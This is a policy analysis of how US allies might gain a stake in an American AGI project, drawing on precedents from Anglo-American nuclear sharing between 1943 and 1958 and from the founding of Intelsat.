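MacAskill's more drastic threat is that allies could ban their citizens from working on American AI projects. A democracy would find this hard to enforce against people who already live in the United States, some of whom could become American citizens. The ban would also antagonise the researchers their government hoped to bring home.

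The US government might lose some of these people through its own rules. Belfield writes that, to keep out a hostile state's spies, many secret government sites require citizenship, sometimes even birth in the country, and staff undergo intrusive vetting and work in cramped, windowless rooms. An American project with these rules would exclude many foreign researchers even if no ally banned them from joining. MacAskill thinks that an international project would recruit more easily, even among Americans, and that its staff would be more willing to accept strict security.

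The value of human researchers could also fall quickly. Abecassis and colleagues consider a scenario in which leading AI systems match or surpass the best experts at AI research. Whoever had those systems would need fewer researchers, and allies would lose much of the leverage their researchers give them.

### Energy and sites

Belfield lists Canada, France and Scandinavia as places with cheap industrial energy and large generating capacity. MacAskill thinks electricity is generally cheaper in the United States than in the other likely founding countries, and that the US could expand its supply more easily than many of them. If he is right, foreign power stations are useful as extra capacity but give allies little leverage.

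Public opposition to data centres in the United States could make foreign sites more attractive. DCD reported that the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, voted in September 2026 to pause new data centre applications. But Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* describes protests against data centres in Canada too. After those protests, AI minister Evan Solomon announced a voluntary agreement with companies to limit noise and pollution.

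Spreading one training run over several countries also slows it down. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train this way. Building a complete cluster at a single foreign site would avoid the delay, but it would give the host government physical control of the machines. Belfield would keep the clusters in the United States for security, so an ally that refused to host one would only leave the project where he already wants it.

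### Markets

EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, or 13.6% of the EU's GDP, according to Brookings. American companies could not quickly replace customers of that size, and those that lost them would press Washington to settle. Large American technology companies have already changed their behavior to keep access to the European market.

MacAskill suggests that allies could threaten to ban all American AI products, but such a ban would first hurt the ally imposing it. Abecassis and colleagues describe a choice between dependency and weakness. A country that adopts American or Chinese AI depends on a foreign government's goodwill, while one that avoids it may fall behind in industry, science and defence. An ally that banned American AI would be choosing weakness unless it had a good alternative ready.

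Narrower purchasing rules are more credible. Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea reserve a fixed share of public purchasing in fields such as telecommunications, defence and robotics, and open their tenders to one another's suppliers. World trade rules limit discrimination against foreign companies but allow exceptions for security. The EU took a first step in June 2026 by proposing the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would have public bodies consider factors other than price, though Brookings doubts that the draft would change many purchases.

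Brookings expects that Washington could retaliate by attaching conditions to licences for AI chips, tightening the rules in cloud contracts, using security relationships as pressure, or restricting semiconductor trade on national security grounds. Washington has also shown that it can cut off access to AI models. When it barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models in June 2026, the company could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Americans lost access as well, which suggests that another such cut-off would also harm the United States.

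### Legitimacy and the fear of rivals

Belfield argues that a rival that expected the United States to win the race to AGI would have three options: accept American dominance, negotiate, or try to stop the project with sanctions, cyberattacks, blockades or threats of military strikes. He argues that allied participation would make an attempt to stop the project less likely. A single leader could secretly decide to use AGI in a surprise attack, but it would be hard to persuade several governments and companies to join in without anyone finding out.

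A joint project would also produce evidence that could reassure a rival. Its members would have to tell one another when a training run was due, how long it would last and how much compute it would use. They could share some of this information with China, along with edited risk assessments, without revealing how the model worked.

How much allied participation would reassure China depends on how much power the allies have. Belfield expects Washington to consult them and then decide for itself, so China might conclude that the allies could delay a dangerous decision but not prevent it. Giving them a veto would reassure China more, but it is the concession Washington would be least willing to make. Even with a veto, China might still see the partnership as a hostile bloc, since its foreign ministry has already objected to closed groupings in AI.

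The United States can also reassure China without its allies' help, and the two countries are already discussing incident warnings and shared testing methods directly. Allies would lose little by withholding their approval of an American project, and their public criticism might strengthen China's case that the project was illegitimate. That would embarrass Washington but would not stop the project's training runs.

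### Building without the United States

Allies could also threaten to build AGI themselves. Abecassis and colleagues argue that a group of bridge powers could reach the frontier by pooling their chips, researchers and data. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article that restates their case, compares training a model to writing a book and using the model to printing copies. Training takes the same effort however many people use the model, so countries would save most by sharing that work. Each could then pay for as much use as it needed.

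The group projects the cost of a leading training run and of the cluster of chips it requires:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

The training cost figures start from Epoch AI's estimate of $480 million for Grok-4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, and grow by a factor of 2.4 each year. The cluster cost figures start from $3 billion for the hardware behind the earlier Grok-3 and grow by a factor of 1.9 each year. Both growth rates continue past trends.

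A group of rich countries could afford these sums, but they cover only one training run and one cluster. They exclude researchers' salaries, and a leading laboratory may need several such projects a year. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge this, and repeat Epoch AI's warning that the method has significant limitations. They also quote much higher forecasts, including one from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who expected training runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, at least four times their own estimate for that year.

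The blueprint relies heavily on Europe for compute. It counts on five EU "gigafactories", very large AI data centres, with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. If each chip matched an H100, 500,000 of them would be about 3% of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI counted worldwide. Newer chips would raise the share. But the EU has fallen behind this schedule. Brookings reports that the European Commission opened the tender only in July 2026, for up to seven sites, and that the first should start work around mid-2028. The tender offers up to €10 billion of public money, half the target announced in 2025, and the Commission hopes to attract another €20 billion from private investors.

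Abecassis and colleagues reply that success doesn't depend only on money, citing DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, whose models came close to the frontier for less. Brookings is more doubtful about Mistral, which now also sells computing capacity and relies increasingly on Nvidia's hardware and Microsoft's money. Brookings advises middle powers not to compete across the whole of AI, and sees little commercial sense in spending heavily on another general-purpose model when good Chinese ones are available at very low cost. It suggests they focus instead on AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and other places where buyers care who controls the system. Even this narrower effort would probably cost several hundred billion dollars over several years.

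Governments have moved closer to the Brookings plan than to a joint attempt at AGI:

- Japan's Noetra project, with investment from 44 companies and organisations, is developing models for robots and industry. It plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips.
- South Korea is funding several national groups of model developers. Epoch AI's list of notable models for 2025 has eight from South Korea, 59 from the United States and 35 from China.
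- Canada has joined EuroHPC, the European body that buys supercomputers jointly. Clubic's *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs* gives its budget as €8.2 billion.
- Canada is also investing C$1.6 billion in Cohere, a Toronto AI company that is in effect taking over Germany's Aleph Alpha, as BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities* reports.

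These projects give the countries more choice but do not end their dependence on the United States. Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, told Politico that Europe and Canada still depend on the gigawatt-scale clusters being built in the United States. Abecassis and colleagues accept that their plan assumes continued access to American chips. Washington could therefore slow the plan by withholding export licences.

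Much of the allies' AI diplomacy concerns rules rather than joint development. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes a call for measures to control frontier models that 20 countries and the EU signed but Britain did not. Canada prefers coalitions on particular issues, combined with its own AI capacity, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*.

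The State Department may also object to an allied project. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft letter from the department to countries that had signed an American declaration on AI. According to Brookings, the draft says countries cannot combine the Pax Silica commitment with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was China's new AI organisation, but the wording could also cover a project among allies. Reuters could not determine whether the department would send the letter.

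MacAskill imagines still tougher tactics. Allies could buy as many chips as possible and promise to use them only in an international project, but they would need American export licences. They could also threaten to race ahead with fewer safety precautions and sell their model weights to China, but this would endanger the allies themselves and destroy the trust a partnership depends on.

Belfield describes a less extreme threat, in which allies move their chip supplies, researchers and energy to a project of their own. He argues that this project could become competitive with an American one, and that either way the move would slow the American project relative to China. He thinks this gives allies some leverage, though he considers a separate project second best. Evidence from 2026 suggests that allies have not yet assembled the alternative that would make the threat convincing.

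### If leaders do or do not expect an intelligence explosion

The value of each incentive depends on what American leaders expect from AI. MacAskill describes one scenario in which they expect it to matter about as much as electricity, flight or the internet, and another in which they take seriously the possibility of an intelligence explosion, where AI systems improve AI and so greatly speed up progress. His examples are a 100,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency within a year and an economy that doubles in size every year.

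He argues that cost-sharing matters more in the electricity scenario. In an intelligence explosion, the United States would accept far higher costs, but allies who feared losing all their power might also carry out threats that now seem absurd. Applied to each incentive in turn, his reasoning gives roughly these results:

| Incentive | AI seems as important as electricity | Leaders expect an intelligence explosion |
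|---|---|---|
| Money | Helpful, because budgets limit the project | Minor, because Washington would pay almost any price |
| Chipmaking | Ordinary purchases mostly suffice | Extra supply could decide the race, and an embargo becomes more plausible |
| Researchers | Useful for many years | Useful at first, less so once AI does the research |
| Energy and sites | A convenience | Valuable only if ready in time |
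| Markets | A real source of pressure on companies | Weak, because lost sales matter less than finishing first |
| Legitimacy | Mainly a diplomatic benefit | Could reduce the risk of an attack |

MacAskill thinks a partnership is more likely if leaders expect an explosion, but that the electricity scenario, or something close to it, is more likely to occur. He therefore suggests making political leaders more aware that an explosion could come soon.

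This warning could backfire. A President convinced that AGI would bring overwhelming power might see more reason to cooperate, or he might decide not to share it with anyone. Trump already says that whoever wins the race "wins", but this has not led him to favour joint development. The warning would help the case for a partnership only if it came with a persuasive account of what could go wrong for a country acting alone.

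### The case for going alone

An American official could accept that allies have valuable things to offer and still refuse to build AGI with them, seeing little reason to give foreign governments votes. The United States already buys their chips, hires their researchers and sells in their markets, and it can get most of what they offer through trade, or through pressure when trade fails. It also has most of the world's AI compute, and its companies can raise more money than any allied government is likely to offer.

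The financial case for partners also weakens as AGI becomes more valuable. Suppose the $1 trillion project proves to be worth $10 trillion. The United States would gain $9 trillion if it paid the full cost alone. Under MacAskill's split, it would pay about $578 billion, including its part of the free shares, and own a stake worth $5.2 trillion, for a gain of about $4.6 trillion. On these terms, partners improve the American return only if the project ends up worth less than about $880 billion, and therefore loses money, so a government confident of success has little financial reason to share the cost.

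This calculation assumes that Washington could raise the full trillion and that allies would contribute only cash. If their chips or researchers made success more likely or brought it sooner, a smaller share could be worth more. But the official could reply that those contributions are available without a partnership.

Control matters more to Washington than profit. MacAskill accepts that an American project might make decisions faster and leak less than an international one. It could also put military uses first. Washington could sell access to the finished system later, when it would know what the technology could do and could bargain from a stronger position. A treaty would commit it to sharing access before it knew what that access was worth. Belfield concedes that the US government may not want to share AGI or its benefits with any other state, and that no joint project could satisfy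 such a government.

MacAskill argues that the United States would give up little. It would hold most of the votes and could decide most questions alone, so allies would be asking for modest concessions and might not need very credible threats. But modest concessions also give allies less reason to take risks for the partnership. A government offered a small stake and a few safeguards is unlikely to cut off chip supplies or endanger its American defence guarantee to get them.

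The case for the United States going alone is weakest where it assumes that other countries will not react. A rival might attack the project, or race more recklessly because it feared that the United States would win alone. Allies might keep selling to American companies while quietly moving their purchases, researchers and investment elsewhere. Americans would also have to trust their own government with AGI, without foreign partners to help check how it was used. For voters and members of Congress who share MacAskill's fear of an AI-enabled dictatorship, allied oversight is itself a benefit, but it would limit the power of the President, who has to agree to it.

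## Nuclear sharing with Britain, 1943 to 1958

The closest precedent for an AGI partnership is the work the United States and Britain did together on the atomic bomb. The two governments pooled their work in 1943, and Congress ended most of the exchange in 1946, then reopened it with a new law in 1958. Britain was a close ally in all three years, so the alliance alone does not explain the changes.

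### The wartime bargain

In 1940 Rudolf Peierls and Otto Frisch, physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only 1 to 10 kilograms of uranium-235. Britain started the first project to design such a bomb in 1941, and its findings helped persuade the United States to begin the Manhattan Project the next year. By early 1943 the American effort was much larger, and its managers had cut back what they told the British. Britain still had scientists whom the Americans wanted, but it could not easily build enormous plants in wartime.

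President Franklin Roosevelt and Prime Minister Winston Churchill restored the exchange at Quebec on 19 August 1943. Under the agreement, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), the two countries would:

- never use the bomb against each other
- not use it against anyone else without each other's consent
- not tell third parties about it without each other's consent
- let the US President decide what commercial benefits Britain would receive after the war
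- set up a Combined Policy Committee in Washington, with three American members, two British and one Canadian

The committee agreed the programme of work and divided up scarce materials. Scientists working on the same problem could exchange information fully, but the committee had to approve separate arrangements for sharing information about the design and operation of large plants. Britain therefore had less access to the industrial knowledge it would need to build its own bomb than to the science.

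Both sides made concessions. Britain contributed its scientists, did not build large plants at home and let Roosevelt decide what commercial rights would be fair. The United States paid most of the cost and accepted a British veto over the use of the atomic bomb. Defense Secretary James Forrestal recorded in *Memorandum of Conversation* that Robert Lovett, who later became under secretary of state, attributed the veto partly to British fear of reprisals if the Americans used the bomb in Europe.

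In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill initialled a memorandum at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, extending the collaboration beyond the war. It covered "military and commercial purposes" and would last until both sides agreed to end it. Roosevelt died the following April. The American officials responsible had no authenticated copy, so Secretary of War Henry Stimson had to ask the British for one. Churchill sent him a photograph of the document with a covering note, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

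### Why the exchange stopped

In November 1945 President Harry Truman signed a new promise of "full and effective cooperation" with the British and Canadian prime ministers, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King. He and Attlee soon disagreed about what it meant. According to R. Gordon Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own atomic projects during the war and was now entitled to help with its new programme. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him it meant designs for plutonium plants.

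American officials also objected to plutonium reactors in a country so exposed to attack. And they feared that they would have to register a new agreement with the United Nations, where they were negotiating over international control of atomic energy.

Congress then restricted the exchange through the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, known as the McMahon Act. The act banned exchanges with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that enforceable international safeguards existed. It also restricted all data on making atomic weapons, producing material for them or generating atomic power. Anyone who passed on such data to help a foreign country could go to prison for up to 20 years, and anyone who did so to injure the United States could face life imprisonment or death. The Quebec and Hyde Park agreements could not override these rules, because only a treaty approved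 by the Senate or an agreement that Congress approved after the act could do so.

McMahon later blamed the break on secrecy. According to *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an encyclopedia article, he told Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no McMahon Act if the senators had seen the Quebec Agreement. He was speaking to a disappointed ally six years after the Act passed. But many of the members of Congress who learned of the agreement in 1947 wanted to cancel it.

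Historians disagree about who was responsible. An essay from Hillsdale College describes Congress and Truman as "either ignorant or dismissive" of Roosevelt's promises. The evidence suggests that Congress was more likely ignorant of them, while Truman was more likely dismissive, since he read even his own 1945 promise as narrowly as he could. In *Dissenting Visions*, Roitto (2015) considers earlier research on British atomic policy too limited and examines the roles of Britain's government and Parliament in 1945 and 1946. British decisions did matter. Arneson lists Britain's plan to produce its own atomic material among the changes that unsettled the wartime arrangement.

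Spying had also raised suspicions before the act passed. In March 1946 British police arrested Alan Nunn May, a physicist who had passed secrets to the Soviet Union while working on the wartime project in Canada.

### Congress learns of the British veto

*Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission, describes how Congress found out. On 5 May 1947 the commission told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw it, that half the uranium ore from the Belgian Congo was going to Britain, though American plants needed it. A week later Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, told the committee about the consent clause. Two powerful Republican senators, Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, were outraged that Britain could veto the use of an American weapon.

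The ore gave Britain something to bargain with. By late 1947 it had a stockpile of about 3,200 tons of uranium, more than it then needed, while the American programme was short of uranium. Vandenberg wanted to make American economic aid conditional on a better division of the ore. The State Department resisted a formal link, but Vandenberg told Lovett that he would propose conditions on aid to Britain if the talks failed.

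The talks produced a provisional compromise on 7 January 1948, which the Americans called a *modus vivendi*. It cancelled the consent clause and gave the United States all the Congo's ore for two years, plus part of the British stockpile if necessary. In return, the United States, Britain and Canada would exchange information in nine fields, including health and safety, the use of isotopes in research and the design of some power reactors. Lovett told the Joint Committee that the exchange seemed "heavily loaded in our favor" (*Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, 1948).

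Congress knew about this agreement but did not vote on it. The negotiators recorded it in the minutes of the Combined Policy Committee, and Lovett's lawyers advised that it did not need Senate approval. Its legal basis was also weak. The commission's general counsel had argued that the McMahon Act allowed exchanges that served the "common defense and security", so cooperation depended on officials continuing to agree that it served that purpose.

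They stopped agreeing within months. In spring 1948 three American scientists visited Britain and reported that its reactors were designed mainly to make plutonium. Britain had already told Washington in March that it was developing atomic weapons, but Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, demanded a review. In August he discovered that a colleague had authorised Cyril Smith, a metallurgist travelling to England, to discuss the "basic metallurgy of plutonium". Strauss alerted Hickenlooper, and another commissioner spent a day and a half trying to reach Smith, who had not yet visited the British laboratory.

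Smith had revealed no secrets, but Hewlett and Duncan write that the incident left the exchange "almost in shambles". In Arneson's milder account, exchanges continued in the nine fields, but more narrowly than Britain wanted. The division of uranium, which mainly benefited the United States, worked smoothly.

In 1949 the Truman administration proposed to replace the arrangement with a full partnership. The three countries would share everything, including weapons information, and would put their large plants in the United States and Canada as far as practical. On 14 July Truman invited congressional leaders to Blair House to hear the plan. Hickenlooper thought it broke the law, and even McMahon doubted that it was legal. Vandenberg said it bailed Britain out yet again, and asked why the United States couldn't make all the weapons and set some aside for British use.

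### The Fuchs case

The three countries resumed negotiations that autumn, shortly after the Soviet Union's first atomic test. In January 1950 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Britain's atomic research laboratory, confessed that he had given atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. American officials had relied on British vetting when they let him work at Los Alamos, where the Manhattan Project designed the bomb. In November 1947 he had been part of the British delegation at a Washington conference to discuss which atomic secrets the three countries could publish.

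The Fuchs spy case was clearly the immediate cause of the talks' failure, but it may not have been the decisive one. Hewlett and Duncan title their account of the end of the talks "Fuchs and failure, 1950". The Joint Committee had already resisted a full partnership the previous summer, when nobody outside the investigation had heard of Fuchs's spying. Without the case, the negotiators would still have needed votes that Acheson did not have.

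Fuchs did make the opponents' strongest argument much harder to answer. In September 1948 an American official had warned the head of Britain's scientific mission that information given to Britain might reach Moscow. The British scientist rejected the suggestion and pointed out that the Americans had never accepted invitations to inspect British security. The warning proved right, since both Fuchs and Donald Maclean, a British diplomat who had helped draft the 1948 compromise, were Soviet agents. Maclean fled to Moscow in 1951.

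### Why Congress reopened the exchange

Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested it in October 1952. Its leaders hoped the test would win back American cooperation, but the United States exploded a far more powerful hydrogen device the following month. Congress had allowed a little more sharing in 1951 through *Public Law 235*, which let the President approve the release of certain restricted data to other nations if he kept the Joint Committee informed. Broad cooperation on weapon design began only in 1958.

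Historians disagree about how much Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and Britain's hydrogen bomb each contributed to the change. The order of events suggests that Sputnik was the immediate cause. The Soviet Union launched it on 4 October 1957, and on 25 October President Dwight Eisenhower promised Prime Minister Harold Macmillan that he would ask Congress to change the law. Britain's first successful hydrogen bomb test came after that, on 8 November. Eisenhower had also favoured sharing for years. At the Blair House meeting in 1949, as a retired general, he said it made no sense to cooperate with Britain on everything except atomic energy. He and Macmillan also wanted to repair the damage from the 1956 Suez crisis, when the United States forced Britain to abandon its invasion of Egypt.

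Britain's own programme also mattered, because the 1958 amendment allowed the United States to share weapon designs only with an ally that had made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. Britain was the only ally that qualified. Its 1952 bomb might have met this condition, but its hydrogen bomb gave American scientists more to learn from the exchange and weakened the case for secrecy. Sputnik explains the timing of the amendment better than Britain's weapons do.

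### The 1958 agreement and its renewals

The two governments signed the US–UK Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958, the day after Eisenhower signed the amendment to the Atomic Energy Act. The agreement allowed them to exchange classified information for developing nuclear weapons. An amendment to the agreement, signed in May 1959, also let them transfer nuclear materials and equipment, but only until a set date. According to CND's *US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement* (2018), a briefing by a British campaign against nuclear weapons, the agreement as a whole had no time limit, but the two countries had to renew the transfer provisions every ten years.

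Britain and the United States removed that deadline from the Mutual Defense Agreement in an amendment signed on 25 July 2024 (IPFM, *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement*, 2024). The President sent the text to Congress, and the change took effect in November. Malcolm Chalmers, the deputy head of RUSI, welcomed it because a future American administration could no longer use renewal as leverage (RUSI, *US and UK plan indefinite extension of nuclear weapons co-operation pact*, 2024). Britain still depends on the agreement, which the Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* calls the basis for cooperation with the United States on keeping the British deterrent safe and reliable.

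### Tests for a new deal

#### Is the promise in statute?

Roosevelt's secret promises lasted three years before Congress overrode them. The 1948 compromise, which Congress knew about but had not approved, began to break down within eight months. The agreement made under the 1958 law is still in force after 68 years.

The comparison exaggerates the effect of legislation, because Britain also had more to offer in 1958. Congress could also repeal a statute. But a public vote would have made it harder for senators to complain that the executive had deceived them, and officials would not have had to rely on a disputed reading of the law. Allies negotiating over AGI would therefore need more than a President's promise, especially if they wanted a veto, because the consent clause was the part of the Quebec Agreement that angered senators most. Britain gave up that clause in 1948 and got very little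 in return.

#### Does the partner bring something of its own?

Uranium put Britain in a position like that of today's allied chipmakers. Washington needed the ore and negotiated to get it, but gave Britain much less information than Britain wanted. Britain also gave up most of its bargaining power in one deal, just as the Americans were looking for ways to reduce their dependence on imported ore. An ally with chips to offer would do better to supply them in stages, each tied to access it had already received.

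British weapons knowledge eventually proved more valuable. A condition like the one in the 1958 law would favour an ally that could already train advanced models. This gives allies a reason to invest in their own AI even if they would rather join an American project, though Britain's experience suggests that the effort could take years to bring benefits.

#### What remains if sharing stops?

In 1946 Britain still had its scientists and what they had learned, which was enough to build a bomb without American help. It lacked large plants and much of the knowledge needed to run them. Roger Makins, a British diplomat, told Dean Acheson that American data would save time, money and effort but was not indispensable.

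An AGI partnership could leave an ally with even less than Britain had. If the ally's researchers worked only in the United States and its government used the models through American servers, Washington could cut off both at once. An ally with trained staff, chips and a copy of the model weights at home could continue on its own, although its model would soon fall behind newer ones.

### Where the comparison with AGI fails

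The largest difference from AI is who owns the technology. The McMahon Act made the Atomic Energy Commission the owner of nearly all plants that could make bomb material, and of the material itself. It also transferred the government's atomic weapons and technical information to the commission. The government therefore already held the weapon designs when Congress decided to share them in 1958. To share the leading AI models, it would first have to obtain them from the companies that own them.

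Secrecy would also be harder to restore with AI. The McMahon Act of 1946 restricted atomic weapons data no matter who held it, and few people outside government projects had any. Researchers publish a good deal of AI work, and engineers move between companies, so ending an official exchange would cut off less of an ally's knowledge than the act did. The ally would still lose access to the newest model weights and unpublished methods.

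The nuclear comparison works better for supply chains. Belfield finds it appealing because frontier training, like making bomb material, needs large, expensive and visible facilities. But he counts only one to three manufacturers worldwide at many steps in the AI supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 for each product with both civil and military uses controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export rules. An ally's supplies from one of those AI steps could be harder to replace than Britain's share of the Congo ore.

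Commercial rights would also matter far more than they did in 1943. Nobody was selling atomic power then, so Churchill could let the American President decide Britain's share of any future industry. Companies already earn billions of dollars from today's AI models, and an ally that accepted the same clause would risk giving up much of what it hoped to gain by joining.

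## Intelsat: a satellite system the United States chose to share

The International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, or Intelsat, built and ran the first global network of communications satellites. The United States had the money and technology to build a network alone, but in 1964 it founded Intelsat with its allies. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes it as a model for an AGI project, alongside the more familiar examples of the Manhattan Project and CERN, the European physics laboratory. The paper's main reason is that satellites, like AGI, were chiefly a commercial technology but also mattered to national power.

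### Why the United States shared its lead

In April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. Two days later President John F. Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. Vice President Lyndon Johnson recommended a moon landing and a global satellite system, and Kennedy announced both to Congress in May. The satellite system seemed likely to bring victory sooner. The United States had launched the first communications satellite in 1958, and the Soviet Union did not launch one until 1965.

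Kennedy's government also wanted influence in developing countries, hoping to keep them from turning communist and to draw their trade away from the former colonial powers. Whoever connected developing countries first would affect what news and entertainment they received, but a network that the United States imposed by itself would have been poor propaganda.

The third motive was to keep AT&T, which handled nearly all international telephone calls from the United States, from controlling the system. In summer 1960 the company told the Federal Communications Commission that it planned a global satellite network. It favoured medium-altitude satellites, which move across the sky, so the network would need many satellites and expensive ground stations. This was probably the fastest way to link the United States with Europe, where most of the telephone traffic was, but it offered little to poorer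 countries. A geostationary satellite stays above one point on the equator and works with simpler ground stations. The Defense Department also preferred geostationary satellites, because forces abroad might be able to carry the stations with them.

Forethought finds no sign that allies pushed Washington into sharing. The government committed to an international system before consulting them or working out how the system would operate. It also did not need their money, because the company it created to build the network raised $200 million from investors in June 1964, as much as the founders expected the whole system to cost.

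Washington needed other governments' consent, however. They had to build ground stations or let Americans build them, and radio frequencies were allocated by an international body in which each country had one vote. The United States could choose how much power to give its partners, but it needed them to run a global network.

### COMSAT and Europe's abandoned rival

US government departments disagreed about who should own the system. The Defense Department wanted a private owner, to avoid waiting for legislation. The State Department wanted public ownership so that diplomats, not AT&T, would deal with foreign governments, and the Justice Department feared a monopoly. The Communications Satellite Act of August 1962 was a compromise that provided for a private corporation, COMSAT, with 15 directors: six for the telephone and telegraph companies, six for the public shareholders and three appointed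 by the President. COMSAT began work on 1 February 1963. The company's own anniversary history, COMSAT (1978), describes its task as building a global commercial system in cooperation with organisations in other countries.

Europeans considered building their own system. British officials looked at one for the Commonwealth, and in 1962 a Commonwealth conference recommended that Britain and Australia talk to Europe before going further (Slotten, 2015, *International Governance, Organizational Standards, and the First Global Satellite Communication System*). European governments then considered threatening the United States with a rival network, but dropped the idea because their technology was too far behind. Instead, they negotiated as a bloc to get the best terms they could.

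The Americans insisted on bringing Canada, Japan and Australia into the talks as a counterweight. They left out the United Nations and the developing countries, partly because the Soviet Union might have delayed UN talks and partly because most developing countries would have wanted one vote each. The Europeans had less reason to object to votes weighted by use of the system, since they made many international calls. Slotten notes that Britain's model was the International Monetary Fund, where votes also depend on money.

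The governments opened the agreement for signature on 20 August 1964, two years after the Satellite Act. They reached it partly by postponing the hardest questions. The agreement was expressly interim, and the United States promised to call a conference on permanent arrangements, which the parties hoped would take effect by 1970. Everyone expected Europe to be in a stronger position by then, so the American negotiators tried to make the interim period as long as possible. It lasted until 1973.

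Construction was also quick. COMSAT ordered the first satellite, Early Bird, before the agreement existed and launched it in April 1965. By then, according to NASA, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Japan had ground stations from earlier experiments. Intelsat achieved global coverage on 1 July 1969, and 19 days later 500 million people watched the moon landing on television, according to the university blog Building the World. The University of Otago reports that more than 60 countries had joined by the end of the decade.

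### Who could block what

An interim committee governed Intelsat, and COMSAT managed the system under the committee's direction. Each member's votes equalled its quota, the percentage of the costs that it paid. Negotiators based the quotas on estimates of international telephone traffic, but they also counted some long-distance American calls, such as those to Hawaii and Puerto Rico, which raised the American quota.

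Forethought gives the initial American share as 60.1% and the lowest it could reach as 50.5%. The treaty's annex, in the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), lists the initial share as 61.0%. Later members could take at most 17% of the quotas, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion, so the American share could fall to 50.6% (83% of 61.0%). The treaty's figure makes more sense, because a share that started at 60.1% could have fallen to 49.9%, and the United States would have lost its majority.

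| Members | Votes at the start | Votes if newcomers took the full 17% |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| European founders | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Newcomers | 0 | 17.0 |

COMSAT could win an ordinary vote alone, though the committee could not meet unless members with another 8.5 votes attended. Fourteen kinds of important decision, including the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts and launches, required at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member had. At the start, COMSAT had 61.0 votes, so these decisions required 73.5.

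Suppose COMSAT wanted to order satellites for the first global network from an American company, and every European member objected. With the support of Canada (3.75 votes), Australia (2.75) and Japan (2.0), it would have 69.5 votes, four too few. It could win by persuading Britain, which had 8.4 votes, or France or Germany, which had 6.1 each. It could also wait, because if the committee had not approved the contract after 60 days, the number of votes COMSAT needed beyond its own fell from 12.5 to 8.5, making 69.5 just enough. It would still need all three non-European allies, since without Japan it would have only 67.5.

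So Europe could delay this contract, but could stop it only if one of the three sided with it. The 60-day rule covered only decisions about Early Bird and the first global network, so a united Europe could block later projects indefinitely under the original quotas. The United States could block anything, because all the other members together had only 39 votes.

New members gradually weakened Europe's position. Once the new members held about 4.4% of the votes, COMSAT could in principle get the extra 12.5 percentage points it needed from them and the three non-European allies, without any European support. This assumes that the new members all voted with the United States and had seats on the committee. A member or group needed a quota of at least 1.5% to have a seat. Forethought reports that the committee made most decisions unanimously in practice. The members presumably bargained with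 these numbers in mind, but the voting record alone cannot show how often Europe's power to delay changed a decision.

### What members received

Each member paid a share of an estimated $200 million. COMSAT's share was $122 million, Britain's $16.8 million and Austria's $400,000. In return, members became part-owners of the satellites and could operate their own ground stations. All users paid a charge that covered running costs, repaid the investment and gave investors a return. Countries that did not join could still lease channels.

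Members also hoped for manufacturing work. Under the treaty, the committee and COMSAT were to spread contracts among members roughly in proportion to their quotas, but only where bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery. Few foreign bids met this condition, because American companies had started earlier and could draw on NASA's research. By 1972 the United States provided 52% of Intelsat's capital, and American suppliers received 92% of its spending, according to the historian Lorenza Sebesta's chapter in *Beyond the Ionosphere* (1997), NASA's history of satellite communication. COMSAT had also preferred to do research in its own laboratories, but pressure from other members raised the share of research that went to outside contractors from 13% in 1968 to 50% in 1972.

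### How freely the technology was shared

The Intelsat treaty entitled members to much less than the "free access to all inventions, technical data and information" that Forethought describes. Contractors had to disclose inventions and data that came directly from their Intelsat work. Members could use these without paying royalties, but only for Intelsat's own satellites, so a European company could not freely use the designs to build a competing system. The treaty also exempted everything about launchers, the rockets that put satellites into orbit, which can be modified to carry nuclear warheads.

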